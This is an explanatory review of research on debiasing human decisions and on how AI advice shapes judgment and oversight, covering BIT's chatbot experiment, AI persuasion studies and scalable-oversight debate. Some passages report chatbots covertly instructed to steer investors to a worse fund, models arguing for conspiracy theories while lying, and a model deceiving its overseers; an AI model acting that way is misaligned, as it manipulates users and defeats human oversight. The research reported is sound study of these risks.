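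*Interventions to Mitigate Bias in Social Work Decision-Making* (Featherston, Shlonsky and colleagues, 2019) searched ten databases and found only four relevant studies, three on mental-health diagnosis and one on whether to return children to their families. An online training course reportedly reduced errors, and so did a nomogram, a chart that does a probability calculation for its user. Asking professionals to consider the opposite had no effect on their decisions.

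The largest body of evidence on professionals concerns implicit bias, meaning automatic associations and stereotypes about characteristics such as race, gender and age. Merla, Gabbert and Scott (2025) reviewed 38 studies of it in *Interventions to Reduce Implicit Bias in High-Stakes Professional Judgements*. They left out studies of anchoring and confirmation bias, so their results apply to most of the biases discussed so far only by analogy. But they required studies to measure decisions, such as whom to hire or how to treat a patient, rather than attitudes.

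Merla and colleagues call an effect strong if it clearly reduced bias across the whole sample, whatever the size of the reduction. Seven of 18 studies that tried to change the decision-maker had a strong effect, compared with 14 of 18 that changed the decision process. However, half of those 14 results come from a single article on how to arrange lists of job candidates, so the contrast is less decisive than it looks.

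Even the seven successes are limited evidence that training carries over to real decisions. In all but about two of the 38 studies, the intervention came immediately before or during the decision, so people had little time to forget it. Only six studies followed up later. In one, people judged job applicants of Arab or Moroccan background more fairly after practising on realistic workplace misunderstandings with feedback and role-play, but the improvement had faded by three months.

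### Awareness is not a changed decision

Many earlier evaluations of anti-bias training relied on questionnaires or the Implicit Association Test instead of measuring decisions. The test uses reaction times to estimate how strongly a person links, say, a racial group with a negative trait. Merla and colleagues cite evidence that scores on these measures predict real behaviour poorly and that improving them rarely makes decisions fairer. Behaviour can also change while attitudes stay the same.

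In two jury studies covered by the review, instructions and videos about implicit bias led mock jurors to discuss bias more during deliberations. The disparities in their verdicts did not shrink, however, and some jurors overcorrected. Judging the training by what jurors said would therefore have made it look successful.

In an article for CREST, a British centre for security research, the reviewers note that anti-bias training is still the most common response, partly because it is easy to introduce and signals good intentions. Where training did change decisions, it usually gave people something specific to do and a chance to rehearse it. The clearest example is a police course of about 12 hours. Officers learned how bias can affect their judgment and concrete ways to treat people fairly and calm a situation down, then practised in realistic simulators with immediate feedback. Their conduct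 in real encounters improved, particularly towards poorer people, and complaints of discrimination fell over the ten months of monitoring.

That was one of only two interventions among the 38 with a strong effect in a real professional setting. The other was a standard protocol for managing labour in childbirth. It lowered the rate of caesareans among Black patients and improved their babies' health, without harming other patients. It added no time to patient care, and it did not depend on clinicians noticing their own bias.

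## Changing the decision procedure instead of the person

The childbirth protocol helped patients by changing the steps clinicians followed. An AI assistant can work the same way, and older procedures of this kind give some idea of what to expect.

### Debiasing and choice architecture

*Mitigating Cognitive Bias to Improve Organizational Decisions* (Fasolo, Heard and Scopelliti, 2024) sorts remedies by how they work. It uses "debiasing" more narrowly than usual, to mean training, warnings and feedback that improve people's own thinking and require effort from them. Choice architecture changes the options or the information so that the less biased choice becomes easier, with no extra effort from the person deciding. A common example is a default, the option that takes effect unless someone changes it.

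The review covers 100 experiments: 32 on debiasing, 62 on choice architecture and 6 on a combination of the two. None compared debiasing directly with choice architecture, so they cannot show which works better. Comparing results across studies doesn't settle the question either, because the debiasing studies averaged 232 participants and mostly took place in laboratories, while the choice-architecture studies averaged 2,254 and more often took place in the field.

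One drawback of choice architecture for oversight is that the designer usually has to know the better option beforehand. A hospital that knew which scans were clear would not need a radiologist to check them. A hospital could make "accept the tool's reading" the default, but that would encourage automation bias. *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?* (Axt and To, 2024) explains that defaults work partly through inertia and partly because people take them as recommendations. Both would also lead radiologists to accept the tool's reading when it was wrong.

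Some changes avoid this problem because they improve the comparison without favouring an answer. In one experiment that Fasolo and colleagues describe, recruiters showed less gender bias when they assessed candidates together than one at a time.

### Consider the opposite

The best-known procedure against confirmation bias is to consider the opposite. Fasolo and colleagues classify it as debiasing because people have to do the thinking themselves. But an organisation can build it into each decision, for example by having people list reasons against their first judgment on a form.

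Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) tested this strategy in *Considering the opposite*, using two experiments with 150 participants in all. One examined how people judge new evidence on a social issue. Earlier research had shown that supporters and opponents of the death penalty each found the studies on their own side more convincing. The other examined how people test their impressions of someone's personality, which they tend to do by asking questions that favour those impressions.

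In two experiments, researchers told some participants to be as fair and unbiased as possible. They led others to consider the opposite, either through direct instructions or through materials that made the opposite possibility more noticeable. When judging a study, for example, these participants asked themselves whether they would have thought as well of it if it had reached the opposite conclusion. In both experiments, considering the opposite corrected people's judgments more than the instruction to be fair did. A wish to please the researchers probably doesn't explain this, since the instruction to be fair made it more obvious what the researchers wanted. The result suggests that people who try to be fair can still lack a method for doing it.

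The method has also worked against other biases. In *Reasons for Confidence*, Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) had people list reasons for and against each possible answer before choosing one. Axt and To report that listing reasons why an answer might be wrong reduced overconfidence. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000) found that experts relied less on an anchor after listing arguments against it.

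The effect on anchoring can be small, however. In *The power of past performance in multidimensional supplier evaluation and supplier selection* (2024), people rated a supplier after seeing a high anchor. Considering the opposite lowered some of the inflated ratings by about 0.3 standard deviations and had no significant effect on others. Even the significant results came from one-sided tests, which count only a change in the expected direction, and would have fallen just short of significance in two-sided tests.

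### Why it works, and when it backfires

Explaining how something could happen makes it seem more likely. *Multiple Explanation* (Hirt and Markman, 1995) describes an experiment in which people read a psychiatric patient's case history and explained why the patient might later have done something, such as join the Peace Corps. They then thought the event more likely, although they knew it was hypothetical. An overseer who writes a justification for a first judgment may likewise become more confident in it.

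Explaining a second outcome counteracts this, possibly because people split the difference between the two outcomes, or feel confused and choose the middle of the scale. Hirt and Markman proposed instead that a second explanation makes people realise the outcome is less predictable than they thought, so they consider further possibilities. These accounts are hard to tell apart when there are only two possible outcomes, so the researchers used questions with at least three, such as whether a trait helps, harms or makes no difference to success in a job.

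Explaining any plausible alternative reduced the bias, even if it was not the opposite of the first explanation. Implausible alternatives did not help. People also considered alternatives that nobody had asked them to explain, which supports the view that the procedure improves thinking and doesn't just push answers towards the middle.

Asking people for too many reasons can also backfire. Sanna and colleagues asked people to list either two or ten thoughts about how a war between the British and the Gurkhas could have ended differently. Listing two made the alternative outcome seem more likely, but listing ten made it seem less likely, apparently because people took the difficulty of finding reasons as a sign that there were few.

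A step also seems to work better when people have to carry it out than when they are just advised to. Fischhoff only advised his volunteers to think of reasons for the wrong answer, and they showed as much hindsight bias as before. In another experiment that Axt and To describe, people had to explain both how a scientific finding might hold up in new data and how it might not, and their hindsight bias shrank. The two experiments also differed in other ways, so this comparison is not conclusive.

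### Null results and the police experiment

Considering the opposite has failed in other tests, including the social work study that Featherston and colleagues found. A more recent experiment, with methods fixed in advance, compared it with two other techniques for reducing confirmation bias. There was little evidence that it stopped people from choosing material that suited their views. The technique also did not significantly reduce their tendency to rate evidence more highly when it supported those views, the same kind of bias that Lord and colleagues had reduced in 1984.

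Research on professionals is scarce. Neal, Lienert and colleagues (2022), in *A General Model of Cognitive Bias in Human Judgment*, searched for studies of bias in forensic mental health and found only three that tested whether a particular remedy worked. In two of the three, the remedy had significant effects.

Lenz, Zohrevand and colleagues (2026), in *What happened and what proves you wrong?*, ran a larger test with 293 current and future German police officers. The officers read about a real Dutch murder for which a court had convicted an innocent man, and the researchers varied two parts of the procedure:

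1. Some officers named the most likely suspect and listed the evidence against him. Others reconstructed two possible scenarios from the evidence.
2. All the officers then saw new evidence that the man could have reached the park at most seven minutes before the crime was over. Some listed how the new evidence supported their first answer, and others how it contradicted it.

Finally, the officers proposed three next steps for the investigation and rated the man's guilt from 0 to 100. Neither change to the procedure affected the guilt ratings. But officers who had looked for contradictions proposed more steps that could prove a theory wrong, and officers who had reconstructed scenarios proposed more steps based on the evidence.

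These changes could still matter in a real investigation, where the next steps determine what evidence turns up. But a procedure can make people's reasoning look better without changing their conclusion. The experiment may also have had little bias to remove. In a pilot study, people who had seen only the incriminating evidence rated the man's guilt at 51 on average and an unknown person's at 41, but the data did not clearly show a real difference.

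### Structured analysis

Intelligence agencies have a procedure for testing explanations against each other, the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, which was developed at the CIA. The analyst lists the possible explanations and the evidence, then marks in a table whether each piece of evidence fits each explanation. Evidence that fits every explanation equally well doesn't help the analyst choose between them. The analyst favours the explanation with the least evidence against it, which is not always the one with the most evidence for it.

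Lenz and colleagues describe mixed results for this and similar methods in criminal cases. Some studies found less confirmation bias and others found no effect, though several of those that found no effect used cases that had not produced a bias to reduce. In one study by O'Brien, telling people to try to disprove their first theory reduced confirmation bias, but only having them list alternatives did not. Hirt and Markman's participants had to explain an alternative, which takes more work than listing one. A table may therefore do little good if an analyst can fill it in without seriously trying to disprove the favoured explanation.

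### Checklists and fixed criteria

A checklist makes people carry out or consider each item before they decide. Its effect alone is often hard to measure because organisations introduce it along with other changes. One hospital intervention in Fasolo and colleagues' review, for example, combined a checklist with warnings and defaults to reduce prescribing errors.

The evidence is clearer for a stricter method, which sets the relevant criteria in advance and combines them by a rule. Axt and To describe a university department where professors gave each graduate applicant a single overall rating. A simple sum of standardised scores for grades, test results and previous university predicted first-year performance better than these ratings did. In an analysis of more than 100,000 bail decisions, a model that used only age and previous missed court dates predicted future missed court dates better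 than the judges' decisions did.

Rules like these reduce noise as well as bias, because they treat identical cases identically. But they work only if the criteria predict the outcome, and they can't account for an unusual fact that nobody put on the list.

### Hiding information and controlling its order

Forensic laboratories can withhold information that should not affect a judgment. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (2025) describes an experiment in which fingerprint examiners reassessed prints they had already judged, after researchers told them either that the suspect had confessed or that he had a verified alibi. The examiners changed 17% of their earlier judgments. Some of those changes may have been noise, since examiners sometimes change their judgments even without new information. *The effects of contextual bias on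 face recognition decisions* (2025) cites a review in which 29 studies from 14 forensic disciplines showed confirmation bias.

An examiner who never hears about a confession can't be influenced by it. Relevant information is harder to deal with, because the examiner needs it but it can still cause bias. *Biased and Biasing* (Dror, 2025) recommends linear sequential unmasking, which controls the order in which examiners see evidence. A fingerprint examiner first studies the mark from the crime scene and only then sees the suspect's print. Otherwise, the examiner may find features in a blurred mark because they are in the suspect's print. The FBI moved towards this order partly because such circular reasoning had contributed to a false match with Brandon Mayfield, an American lawyer.

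An expanded version covers other kinds of evidence. According to *Evaluating the validity of testimony* (2024), experts should start with the information that is most objective, most relevant and least likely to bias them. A pathologist, for example, should examine the body before reading about the case. Overseers who decide before seeing an AI's advice follow the same principle.

The studies of context measure how much harm it does, but not how much of that harm changing the order of information prevents. Someone must also decide what counts as irrelevant, and a mistake could hide something the examiner needs.

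### Averaging independent judgments

Averaging the judgments of several people reduces noise without requiring anyone to think differently. If *n* people make independent judgments with the same bias and noise, the error of their average is

mean squared error = bias² + noise² / *n*

For the reviewers in the earlier example, with a bias of 3 and noise of 4, averaging four independent judgments cuts the squared error from 25 to 9 + 16/4 = 13. A hundred reviewers would only bring it down to about 9.2, because averaging doesn't reduce the bias they share.

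The gain also shrinks if reviewers tend to make the same mistakes on the same cases. If the variable parts of their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average of four judgments has a squared error of 19 instead of 13. Reviewers who discuss a case first, or who all consult the same assistant, can lose much of their independence.

One person can get part of the benefit alone. Axt and To describe an experiment in which people estimated quantities such as the weight of a grand piano, then guessed what someone who disagreed with them would say. Averaging the two guesses was more accurate than averaging the first guess with what they imagined someone who agreed with them would say.

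### Help at the moment of decision

These procedures suggest the best argument for AI assistance, which is that help at every decision removes the first two steps of transfer, recognising that a lesson applies and recalling it. A radiologist reading the fortieth scan of the day does not have to remember to look for evidence against a first impression if the software prompts for it before accepting the report. The radiologist also does not have to retain the lesson for months or transfer it to a new task.

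A printed form has the same advantage, but its question is the same for every case. An AI assistant can examine the case and suggest a specific alternative, which could matter a great deal if only plausible alternatives reduce bias. It can also help with the third step, applying the lesson, where the Dutch students struggled even after a reminder. For example, it could show the radiologist where a small bleed would be easiest to miss on this scan. Some assistants go further and write the opposing arguments.

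The benefit, however, depends on the assistant being available, correct and used. In the earlier invented example, an assistant raises accuracy by about 9 points. If it is available for 90% of decisions and overseers use it for 60% of those, the average gain falls to about 5 points. This assumes they use it on a typical mix of cases. If they use it only for doubtful cases, where it is right less often, it can make their decisions worse.

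Even an assistant that only asks questions can do harm. Explaining an alternative makes it seem more likely, whether or not it is true, so a persuasive but mistaken suggestion could lead a radiologist to abandon a correct reading. A form with the same question for every case cannot single out a particular wrong answer.

Making help available does not ensure that people use it. After the Dutch murder case, police introduced a devil's advocate, an investigator from outside the team who challenges its theories. Lenz and colleagues report that this can encourage critical thinking, but that the effects are subtle and depend heavily on how open the team leader is to criticism. An overseer can dismiss a prompt on a screen even more easily than a team leader can dismiss a devil's advocate.

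The benefits of choice architecture may also be limited to the decision it was designed for. Fasolo and colleagues consider it very unlikely that these benefits will spread to other decisions. For example, a radiologist whose scan software prompts them to look for contrary evidence may be no better at questioning a laboratory result that arrives without the prompt.

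## AI advice tested against well-known biases

Researchers have started to test AI advice on classic problems from research on cognitive bias, which already provide a measure of how biased people are without help.

### The Behavioural Insights Team experiment

In August 2025 the Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), a British behavioural-science organisation, ran an online experiment with adults in the UK and the US. BIT's *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) gives results for the 3,793 people who remained after BIT removed the fastest 5%. The assistant was a chatbot called Pip, which ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash model. BIT assigned people at random to four groups:

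- **No AI.** People answered alone.
- **Optional AI.** People could open a chat with Pip under each question.
- **Required AI.** People had to send Pip at least one message before they could answer.
- **Reflective AI.** People had to send a message, but BIT had instructed Pip to ask open-ended questions and not to give answers.

Four of the problems tested a bias. Each problem had two versions, and each person saw only one version of it. The difference between the answers to the two versions measures the bias.

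In the sunk-cost problem, people had booked a hotel room for a club meeting when the local library offered them a better room for free. Half had already paid the full $300, and half only a $30 deposit, with $270 due on the day. Neither payment was refundable. The library is the better choice in both versions, but moving saves the club $270 only in the second, so part of the gap between the two groups' choices may be a sensible response to that saving.

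The outcome-bias problem was about a taxi driver with two routes to the airport. Drivers were late 11% of the time on one route and 15% of the time on the other. The driver took the more reliable route, and the passenger either caught the flight or missed it. People then chose a route for the next trip.

To test anchoring, BIT asked people whether the number of babies born in the US each day was above or below a number, either 100 or 50,000, that it told them was random. They then gave their own estimate. The true figure is about 9,900.

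The decoy effect is the tendency to favour an option more when a clearly worse version of it is also offered. People chose between an online magazine subscription for $59 and a print-and-online subscription for $125. Half of them also saw a decoy, a print-only subscription for $125.

The table shows the gap between the two versions in each group. For the decoy, this gap is the drop in the share of people choosing the cheap online subscription. Several figures are sums of BIT's regression estimates.

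| Bias | No AI | Optional AI | Required AI | Reflective AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost (points) | 29 | 23 | 16 | 24 |
| Outcome bias (points) | 32 | 26 | 10 | 25 |
| Anchoring (median estimate) | 24,000 | 10,000 | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| Decoy (points) | 10 | 18 | 30 | 17 |

With required AI, all four gaps differed significantly from those without AI. Optional AI significantly changed only anchoring and, less clearly, the decoy effect. Reflective AI did not significantly change any of the four.

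### Why the decoy effect grew

Without AI, adding the print-only decoy did not make more people choose the print-and-online subscription, so BIT failed to reproduce the usual effect. When participants had to use AI, however, the share choosing the cheap subscription fell from about 85% without the decoy to about 55% with it.

BIT's own trials of Pip suggest a reason. When there was no decoy, Pip's advice could describe the $125 price as an anchor meant to influence the buyer, which made the cheap option look honestly priced. BIT considers this a misuse of the idea of anchoring. When there was a decoy, Pip could correctly identify it and explain that it pushed people towards the print-and-online subscription. In the same reply, it then recommended that subscription as the most logical choice "based on a direct comparison", which is the comparison a decoy prompts buyers to make.

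Pip could therefore name the bias in its advice and still lead people into it. A stronger model might well avoid this mistake, but BIT's participants didn't notice it.

### Questions instead of answers

BIT created the reflective version because of concerns that relying on chatbots weakens people's own thinking. Pip's instructions included sample questions such as "What are we assuming is true here from the start?" On two problems, people who got this version did worse than people without AI. Among those who saw the anchor of 100, the median estimate was about 300, even further from the truth than the 589 without AI. Among those who had paid only a deposit, about 30% kept the hotel, compared with 23% without AI.

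The reflective version did affect answers to a moral dilemma in which someone can save five people from a runaway train by causing one death. Most people accept switching the train to another track but not pushing a man off a bridge. With reflective AI, the gap in acceptance between the two cases was about 14 points smaller. BIT suggests this was because people noticed how similar the cases were. But some moral theories treat the cases differently, so more consistent answers are not necessarily better.

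A second experiment, reported in *GenAI Improves Decision-Making* (Wyszynski, Westermann and colleagues, 2025), also found no benefit from encouraging reflection. In it, 434 people made decisions before and after a single exchange with ChatGPT, which was given either standard instructions or instructions meant to make users reflect. Bias fell in every scenario with the standard version, and the reflective instructions did not reduce it further, though the researchers had expected them to. The improvement is hard to attribute to ChatGPT, because both of these groups used it and people may change their answers simply because they are deciding a second time.

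These results are stronger evidence against asking general questions than against helping people reason in other ways. Considering a plausible alternative reduced bias in Hirt and Markman's experiments, but a question about assumptions leaves people to think of such an alternative themselves.

### After BIT removed the AI

BIT then gave everyone two new problems without Pip. One offered gym memberships, with or without a decoy. The other asked how likely people were to see a film with terrible reviews if they had, or had not, already bought a ticket. Neither bias differed significantly between the groups. Pip had helped people ignore the cost of a hotel room minutes earlier, but this benefit did not carry over to the cinema ticket, and neither did the larger decoy effect to the gym memberships.

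This test lasted only a few messages, so it provides little evidence about the effects of months of use. Longer help can even leave people worse off. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) found this when people lost access to GPT-5 partway through a set of fraction problems.

### The people who gave up

Many people quit BIT's experiment when they had to use the chatbot. Of those who started, 94% finished without AI, 83% with optional AI, 70% with required AI and 65% with reflective AI. The chatbot took up to 10 seconds to reply, and the median time to finish rose from about 6 minutes without AI to nearly 10 with required AI.

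Random assignment makes groups alike at the start, but BIT could compare only the people who finished. Finishers were younger than those who quit, less likely to have a job and more likely to have an above-median income. Finishers looked similar across groups on the characteristics BIT recorded, but the groups may have differed in patience or willingness to take advice, which could affect their answers.

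BIT therefore calculated worst cases. It removed people from the groups with fewer dropouts until the completion rates matched, choosing those whose removal would change the result most. Matching the required-AI group meant removing about a quarter of the people who finished without AI. In these worst cases, some of the results could shrink substantially or even reverse.

Dropout alone probably doesn't explain the improvements, though. The reflective group lost more people than the required-AI group, yet none of its four biases fell significantly. In practice, radiologists can't drop out of their work as participants can drop out of a study, but they might send a slow chatbot an empty message to get past it.

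### A chatbot with instructions to promote one fund

BIT did not control whether Pip's advice was good. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, did control this, using OpenAI's GPT-5 mini. Each investor in their experiment decided how many of 100 tokens to put into an index fund in each of six periods, then chose between two providers tracking the same index. Provider A charged 2 tokens per purchase and 9% of the final value. Provider B charged 6 tokens and 3%. If an investor puts in *x* tokens each time, the final value is proportional to

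(*x* − purchase fee) × (1 − management fee)

For an investment of 45 tokens, A gives 43 × 0.91 = 39.1 and B gives 39 × 0.97 = 37.8, so A is better. For 100 tokens, A gives 89.2 and B gives 91.2, so B is better. The two are equal at about 67 tokens. Every investor therefore has a correct choice, whatever the market does.

The chatbot had both fee schedules and the investor's chosen amount. The researchers instructed it to promote one provider, chosen at random, and did not tell investors. Without advice, 63.7% of investors chose the better provider. That share rose to 87.2% when the chatbot promoted the better provider and fell to 34.4% when it promoted the worse one. When the researchers simply asked the model for the better provider, it picked correctly in 99% of 1,000 trials.

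Good advice added 23.6 points and bad advice removed 29.3. By the break-even formula from the first section, the chatbot would have to promote the right provider more than 55% of the time to help investors overall.

That average combines two groups of investors with very different results. Those who invested 67 tokens or more chose correctly 87.7% of the time without advice, perhaps because many just looked for the lower management fee, which happened to be the right rule for them. Good advice from the chatbot raised this to 95.0% and bad advice cut it to 48.4%, so the advice would have to be right 84% of the time to match their accuracy without it. Those who invested less chose correctly only 28.1% of the time without advice and 74.4% with good advice, so for them the advice would have to be right only 21% of the time. An expert overseer is more like the investors who already chose well,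 who lost far more accuracy from bad advice than they gained from good advice.

Investors who learned that the chatbot came from their bank, and that the bank had a financial interest in their choice, followed it just as readily. Human advisers, who earned a commission for steering investors to one provider, had less influence than the chatbot. When they promoted the worse provider, 48.8% of investors still chose the better one. When the advisers were professional financial advisers, 38.4% did, which was close to the chatbot's result, but this comparison was smaller and exploratory.

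### Executives and donors

Experienced professionals can still use AI advice badly. In *Research: Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions*, Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025) asked nearly 300 managers and executives to forecast Nvidia's share price. Those who then consulted ChatGPT became more optimistic and more overconfident, and their forecasts got worse, while those who talked to their peers became more cautious and their forecasts improved. The rise in overconfidence is more informative than the difference in accuracy, because everyone forecast the same share and a single price determined whether optimism or caution looked correct.

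Advice from a newer model did not always change people's decisions. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations but neither changes incentivised behaviour*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked people how they would split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another person and some with no one. People found the AI's advice much more convincing than human advice (*d* = 0.91), but average donations did not differ significantly: £25.8 after AI advice, £28.3 after human advice and £30.4 without any.

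One possible reason is that the AI's suggestions were close to those of human advisers. When it named an amount, it suggested £36.7 on average, compared with £35.9 for the human advisers. When asked directly, without a conversation, the same model gave all £97 to charity 20 times out of 20. Tests of a model on its own may therefore be a poor guide to the advice it gives a user who has already stated a preference.

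### Better reasoning or a supplied answer

AI advice could make people look less biased either by improving their reasoning, for example by helping them see why money already spent is irrelevant, or by supplying an answer that they adopt. If it improves their reasoning, they should become better at rejecting wrong advice, and they may benefit even when the assistant withholds its answer. If it only supplies the answer, how well they do will depend on whether that answer is right.

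In BIT's anchoring test, AI seems to have reduced the bias by supplying the answer. Among people required to use AI, BIT's regression estimates a median of about 8,800 births after the low anchor and 9,700 after the high one, an even smaller gap than the 2,000 in its main result. Without AI, the medians were about 600 and 24,000. Knowing about anchoring might make someone distrust the number 100, but it would not tell them that the true figure is near 9,900. When Pip withheld the answer, the gap between the two medians stayed at about 20,000. The decoy result is also consistent with people adopting the AI's answer, because choices moved in the direction of Pip's incoherent advice.

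The sunk-cost result fits either explanation. Pip gave a clear argument for the library as well as a recommendation, so some people may have understood the argument even though they didn't apply it to a cinema ticket. People often understand a lesson without applying it to a new case.

An experiment that made the AI right or wrong at random provides stronger evidence. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave 359 people seven problems, each with a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known problem of this type, a bat and ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball seems to cost 10 cents but costs 5. Some people worked alone, and others could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o, which gave either the correct answer or the tempting one, with a short explanation.

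People working alone got 45.8% of the problems right. People with access to the chatbot got 71.0% right when it was correct and 31.5% when it was wrong. They consulted it on just over half of the problems, and when they did, they followed 92.7% of its correct answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones.

Copying is enough to reproduce these results. Suppose that people who didn't consult the chatbot did as well as people without access, and that everyone who rejected a wrong answer found the right one. Expected accuracy is then

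- chatbot right: 54.4% × 92.7% + 45.6% × 45.8% = 71.3%
- chatbot wrong: 52.8% × 20.2% + 47.2% × 45.8% = 32.3%

Both figures are within a point of what Shaw and Nave measured. The calculation produces them without assuming that anyone's reasoning improved, although its assumptions are rough. People showed some judgment, rejecting the chatbot's wrong answers more often than its right ones (20.2% against 7.3%). But access to the chatbot raised their average confidence from 65.3% to 77.0%, even though about half of its answers were wrong.

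Explanations can raise confidence without raising accuracy. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people solved visual puzzles alone, then saw the AI's answer, then an explanation of it. Their accuracy rose after the answer and stayed level after the explanation, while their confidence rose only after the explanation. Because the explanation always came last, it could improve accuracy only by correcting people who were still wrong after seeing the answer.

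Showing an AI's reasoning can also make people defer to it when they shouldn't. Participants in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025) knew that the AI lacked a crucial piece of information they had. They agreed with it 77.3% of the time when they couldn't see its reasoning and more than 81% of the time when they could.

Overall, the evidence suggests that most of the large effects come from people adopting answers the AI supplied. This is a serious problem for oversight, where the person's job is to catch an AI system's mistakes, though not for someone choosing a fund with an honest and accurate chatbot. An overseer who adopts advice from the system under review provides no check on it. If the advice comes from a separate assistant, that assistant is doing the checking, and the person adds little beyond formal approval.

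### An experiment that could separate the two

To tell better reasoning from supplied answers, an experiment would need to vary the answer and the reasons separately. It could assign people at random to one of four conditions:

1. no assistance
2. an answer without reasons
3. reasons or case-specific questions without an answer
4. an answer with reasons

The researchers would make the assistant's answers wrong in a random share of cases. If the reasons improve people's thinking, people who see only reasons should do better than people with no help. People who see an answer with reasons should also reject more wrong answers than people who see the answer alone, without rejecting more right ones. Finally, participants would judge new cases without AI to test whether any of the improvement carries over.

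Participants should talk to a live assistant rather than read screenshots of AI advice. *Experimenting with GenAI*, an INSEAD working paper, compared the two and found that screenshots can overstate the effect of the advice. It also found that hidden instructions to the assistant could shift entrenched biases substantially, and that success depended on how people used the assistant. The assistant would have to reply quickly, and the unaided group could wait just as long before answering, so that delays don't make more people drop out of some groups than others.

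*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a trial that tests whether a nudge makes physicians more careful with AI advice. In the trial, 72 physicians with training in AI assessed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. Since all the physicians had access to complete recommendations, the trial can't show whether ChatGPT's reasons alone would have improved their diagnoses.

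## AI that argues both sides of a question

An assistant that gives one answer leaves the overseer to think of objections to it, but the assistant could supply them itself. If a radiologist sees no bleed on a scan, the assistant could make the best case that there is one, or set out the case for each reading. This is the "consider the opposite" technique, with software rather than the overseer finding the opposing reasons.

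AI safety researchers have studied the idea mainly as a way to supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors, a problem they call scalable oversight. Their main method is debate, and they usually compare it with consultancy, where the judge hears only one side. They hope that a judge who could not find the flaw in an expert's argument will recognise it when a second expert points it out.

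### Whether true arguments persuade better

Debate works only if true arguments tend to persuade judges better than false ones. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a safety method in 2018, and argued that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie.

How large an advantage truth needs depends on how often the judge is right beforehand. Let *c* be the share of cases the judge gets right before hearing any arguments. Let *r* be the share of wrong judgments that the arguments correct, and *w* the share of right judgments that they overturn. Accuracy then changes by

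(1 − *c*)*r* − *cw*

A judge who starts at 50% accuracy becomes more accurate whenever *r* is larger than *w*. At 75%, the judge has three times as many right judgments to lose as wrong ones to correct, so *r* must be more than three times *w*. The correct side must therefore have a much larger advantage to improve an expert's accuracy than to improve a novice's.

There is some direct evidence that truth's advantage in persuasion can be small. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026), researchers had several leading language models argue for or against conspiracy theories in conversations with people. When the models were allowed to lie, they could substantially raise belief in the theories as well as lower it, with no consistent advantage for truth. People also trusted AI more after a model argued for a theory than after it argued against one.

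However, arguments against the theories produced more of the large changes in belief, and later corrections reversed the effect of the false arguments. Instructing the models to give only accurate information made them far less effective at promoting the theories. These conversations were one-sided, so they do not show what happens when a second AI system can reply. But an assistant that argues both sides could follow the same instruction and make the weaker case without inventing facts.

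### Questioning a model that is usually right

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested whether people could improve on a model they knew was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". In Study 1, 192 people answered four two-choice questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, a constructed language. They gave a first answer, questioned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and answered again. The researchers chose the questions so that the model, when asked directly, was right on exactly three of each person's four.

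Half of the participants read the model's argument for each answer before they questioned it. The other half went straight to the conversation.

People were right 55% of the time on their own and 71% after talking to the model. They would have scored 75% by copying its answer. Those who had read both arguments scored 73% and the others 69%, but the difference was not significant.

Reading both arguments made people move less towards the model's answer than the other group did. They were also right more often when that answer was wrong, but the researchers had not planned this second comparison, so it needs a further test. The arguments did not clearly make people better at moving towards the model only when it was right.

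The arguments also worsened calibration. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the probabilities people give and the truth, so lower is better. It was 0.376 for people who had read both arguments and 0.329 for the others. Recchia and colleagues explain that the others scored better overall because they were more confident in a model that was usually right.

The researchers also examined how people avoided the model's mistakes. Each participant faced one question that the model had got wrong, and 72 of the 192 answered it correctly. In 20 of those 72 conversations, the model switched to the correct answer on its own. Another 12 involved slips, prior knowledge, outside help or no useful information. In the remaining 40, people got the model to contradict itself, pieced together the right answer from what it wrote, or both.

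Questioning exposed the model's mistake, or helped people work around it, in only about one in five cases. It would probably expose fewer mistakes in a newer model that contradicts itself less, or in one that is good at deceiving people.

### When research makes a wrong answer look right

Study 2 gave people more time and access to outside sources. The researchers hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each over several weeks, on law, surgery and Lojban translation. For every question, the freelancers followed the same steps:

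1. They gave a probability for each answer.
2. They read the answer and reasoning of GPT-4, which was again right 75% of the time, and could change their probabilities.
3. They researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without using AI.
4. They gave their final probabilities.

Half of them also received six research questions from GPT-4, meant to help them check its answer. The questions did not improve accuracy, which was 73% with them and 74% without. For the problems GPT-4 got wrong, experts judged that only about 40% of its questions would have pointed a non-expert in a useful direction.

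In both groups, online research made people more confident in the model's answer, even when it was wrong. This happened even among freelancers who earned a $15 bonus for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute it to confirmation bias, suggesting that people became more confident whenever they found support for any of the model's claims. For example, a wrong answer about contract law might cite three real rules and misapply one, and a search would confirm that all three exist.

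Misleading search results could also explain some of the rise in confidence, because the questions were hard even for people who never saw the model's answer. Ten people who researched them without AI also averaged 73% accuracy, but their scores varied much more, with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points, compared with 4 among freelancers who saw only GPT-4's answer. Two of the ten scored about 90% and 88%, higher than anyone in the main study, and two scored 50% and 58%. Ten people are too few to prove much, but we would expect this difference in spread if shared advice reduces noise by pulling strong and weak researchers towards the same answers.

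### An earlier success re-examined

By contrast, Bowman and colleagues found in a 2022 experiment that people talking to a language model did better on difficult questions than either the people or the model alone. The researchers suggested that cross-examining the model had helped.

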